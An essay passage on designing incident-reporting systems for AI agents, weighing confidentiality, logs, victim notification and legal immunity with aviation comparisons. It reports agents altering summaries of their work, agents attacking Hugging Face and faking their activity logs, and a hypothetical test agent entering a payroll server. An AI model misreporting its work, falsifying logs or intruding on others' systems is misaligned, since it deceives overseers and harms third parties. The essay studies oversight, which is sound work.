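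There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. SAFE's membership partly addresses this, because it is supposed to include cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that only use AI agents. A report from one of thousands of companies using the same coding agent could be anonymous even if everyone knew who had built the agent. The agent's developer would then get bad publicity from a report it hadn't sent.

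### Logs and access to them

Developers can log what their agents do, so an inspector with access to the logs could find incidents that no employee witnessed or reported. In the earlier model, automatic records could raise the share of incidents noticed, and if inspectors read them, the share that people volunteer would matter less. Much of the argument about candor would then shift to who may see the logs, how long developers must keep them and whether anyone reads them.

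Logs alone would not be enough to detect and explain every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors also produce many false alarms, which people have to sort through. Agents' memory systems may not preserve enough for an investigator to trace what happened, especially when many agents work together. A developer could also record incidents without analyzing them, as the FAA did before the collision over Washington.

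Some records also come from the agent itself. ASRS can rely on a pilot's account partly because the pilot gains nothing by making it flattering, but an agent's account of its work can be misleading, as GPT-5.6 Sol's altered summaries show. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also faked parts of their activity logs. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot edit.

They may also want records that the developer cannot edit or delete. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal that companies that rent out computing power should keep records for AI governance. Such a company could confirm when an agent ran and perhaps what it contacted. However, detailed monitoring of how people use models threatens their privacy, and a developer that owns its computers would have no outside record-keeper.

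Even with good logs, it is unclear how to count incidents. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries from one model and published them as one case. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. A regulator that compared developers by their number of incidents would favor those that grouped more failures into each incident.

### Victims with their own evidence

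The owner of a hacked server often has traces the intruder left, whereas a person who catches an infection from a laboratory worker may never learn its source. The server's owner never promised confidentiality, so a confidential reporting system cannot stop them from publishing those traces.

A developer gains less from reporting an incident in confidence if the victim may tell a journalist, but it also has less to lose by reporting, since the incident may become public anyway. A confidential channel is most valuable for failures that stayed inside the company, such as OpenAI's two cases of altered summaries, because the public is least likely to learn of them otherwise.

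### One harmless break-in under three systems

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's ability to find software flaws, and someone forgets to close an internet connection. On a Friday, day 0, the agent enters a small payroll company's server with a password it found online. It looks at some file names, finds nothing useful and leaves without changing anything. An engineer notices this in the logs on day 10, a Monday.

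If public exposure is the only system, the developer can repair the connection and say nothing. The payroll company is unlikely to investigate a login that looks ordinary in its server's records, so probably nobody outside the developer will ever hear of the incident. If researchers find the traces months later, the public, regulators and other developers all learn of the incident and the developer's name at the same time. That prospect might persuade the developer to publish first, or to check its connections more carefully before the test.

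Under a purely confidential system with SAFE's limit of four business days, the developer reports to a neutral body by day 14. The body asks questions and, say two weeks later, warns other developers about the faulty setup without naming anyone, so they can fix it before their own agents escape. But the payroll company is not told, so it does not change the password, which is still online. SAFE's draft avoids this by requiring members to notify affected organizations. The payroll company could then tell the press, so a system that treats victims fairly cannot keep everything confidential.

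If the reporting system publishes serious events and protects reports of minor ones, its treatment of this incident depends on how it defines "serious". If the sole test is actual harm, the incident is a near miss and is reported confidentially. If the rule instead requires publication whenever an agent enters someone else's computer system, the developer would notify the payroll company on day 11 and the regulator by day 14, and publish a named account by day 40. If an agent tried the same connection but found it closed, the event would still be a protected near miss.

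| Who learns of the break-in | Exposure only | Confidential only | Split, with unauthorized entry published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| The payroll company | If it or a researcher finds the traces | Never, unless the rules require notice | Day 11 |
| The regulator | If someone publishes | Never | Day 14 |
| Other developers | If someone publishes | Day 28, without names | Day 28, without names |
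| The public | If someone publishes | At most a general lesson | Day 40, with names |

A rule based on entry is easier to apply than one based on potential harm, because investigators can usually tell from logs whether the agent got in, whereas people could argue indefinitely about how much harm it might have done. The rule resembles Canada's practice of counting laboratory exposures instead of illnesses. The event would stay in the same category even if the payroll company later found that the login had locked an account and delayed someone's wages. But developers run so many agents that a public list of every unauthorized entry might bury the serious ones, much as nuisance alarms did in the control tower at Washington.

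### Should companies get immunity?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues for safe harbors on the ground that developers hesitate to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. Evidence from aviation partly supports this. Four American airlines left a voluntary program after courts forced disclosure of reports, and reports rose in Denmark after a law combined a duty to report with immunity.

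The argument against immunity is that it would let the developer escape responsibility for risks it imposed on others. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, but a developer that skimps on securing its tests saves money while the payroll company bears much of the risk. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity after so many containment failures. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see a plane without the pilot's report, while the authorities can't see an AI developer's systems in the same way. He concludes that a body relying on volunteered evidence has little leverage, though the same difference could be an argument for immunity, because the authorities need the report more.

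The effect of immunity depends on what it covers. A regulator could waive its own penalties, as the FAA does. A law could bar the use of the report as evidence while leaving the logs and other facts available, or it could stop victims from suing at all. Aviation has precedents for the waiver and for restrictions on using the report, but ASRS has never prevented an injured passenger from suing an airline. A developer that asked for protection from its victims' lawsuits would therefore be asking for more than pilots get. In the payroll case, a waiver and a protected report would take almost nothing away from the victim, since it has little to sue over and could still get the logs.

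The FAA's other conditions fit companies badly. Its waiver excludes anyone found in violation within the previous five years, which is reasonable for one pilot but might make a developer running thousands of agents ineligible almost at once. The waiver also requires the violation to be inadvertent. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it deliberately switched off their usual safety filters for the test. A law for developers would have to specify whether this requirement applies to the break-in or to the decision to run the test without those filters. It could also withhold protection from a company that failed to notify victims, deleted its logs or let the same fault recur after a warning.

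As an alternative to immunity, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. This would reward reporting without taking anything from victims, but someone outside the developer would have to recognize bad faith, which again requires access to the logs.

Nobody has shown that AI companies would report more if they had immunity. Several disclosed incidents in 2026 without it, but mostly ones that outsiders might have discovered anyway. A pilot of the kind GovAI proposes could test this by offering protection only for failures that stayed inside a company and left no victim. Outsiders would be less likely to discover those failures, so an increase in reports would be hard to attribute to fear of exposure. Inspectors would still have to compare the reports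 with a sample of the companies' logs to tell whether companies were reporting a larger share of their failures or having more of them.
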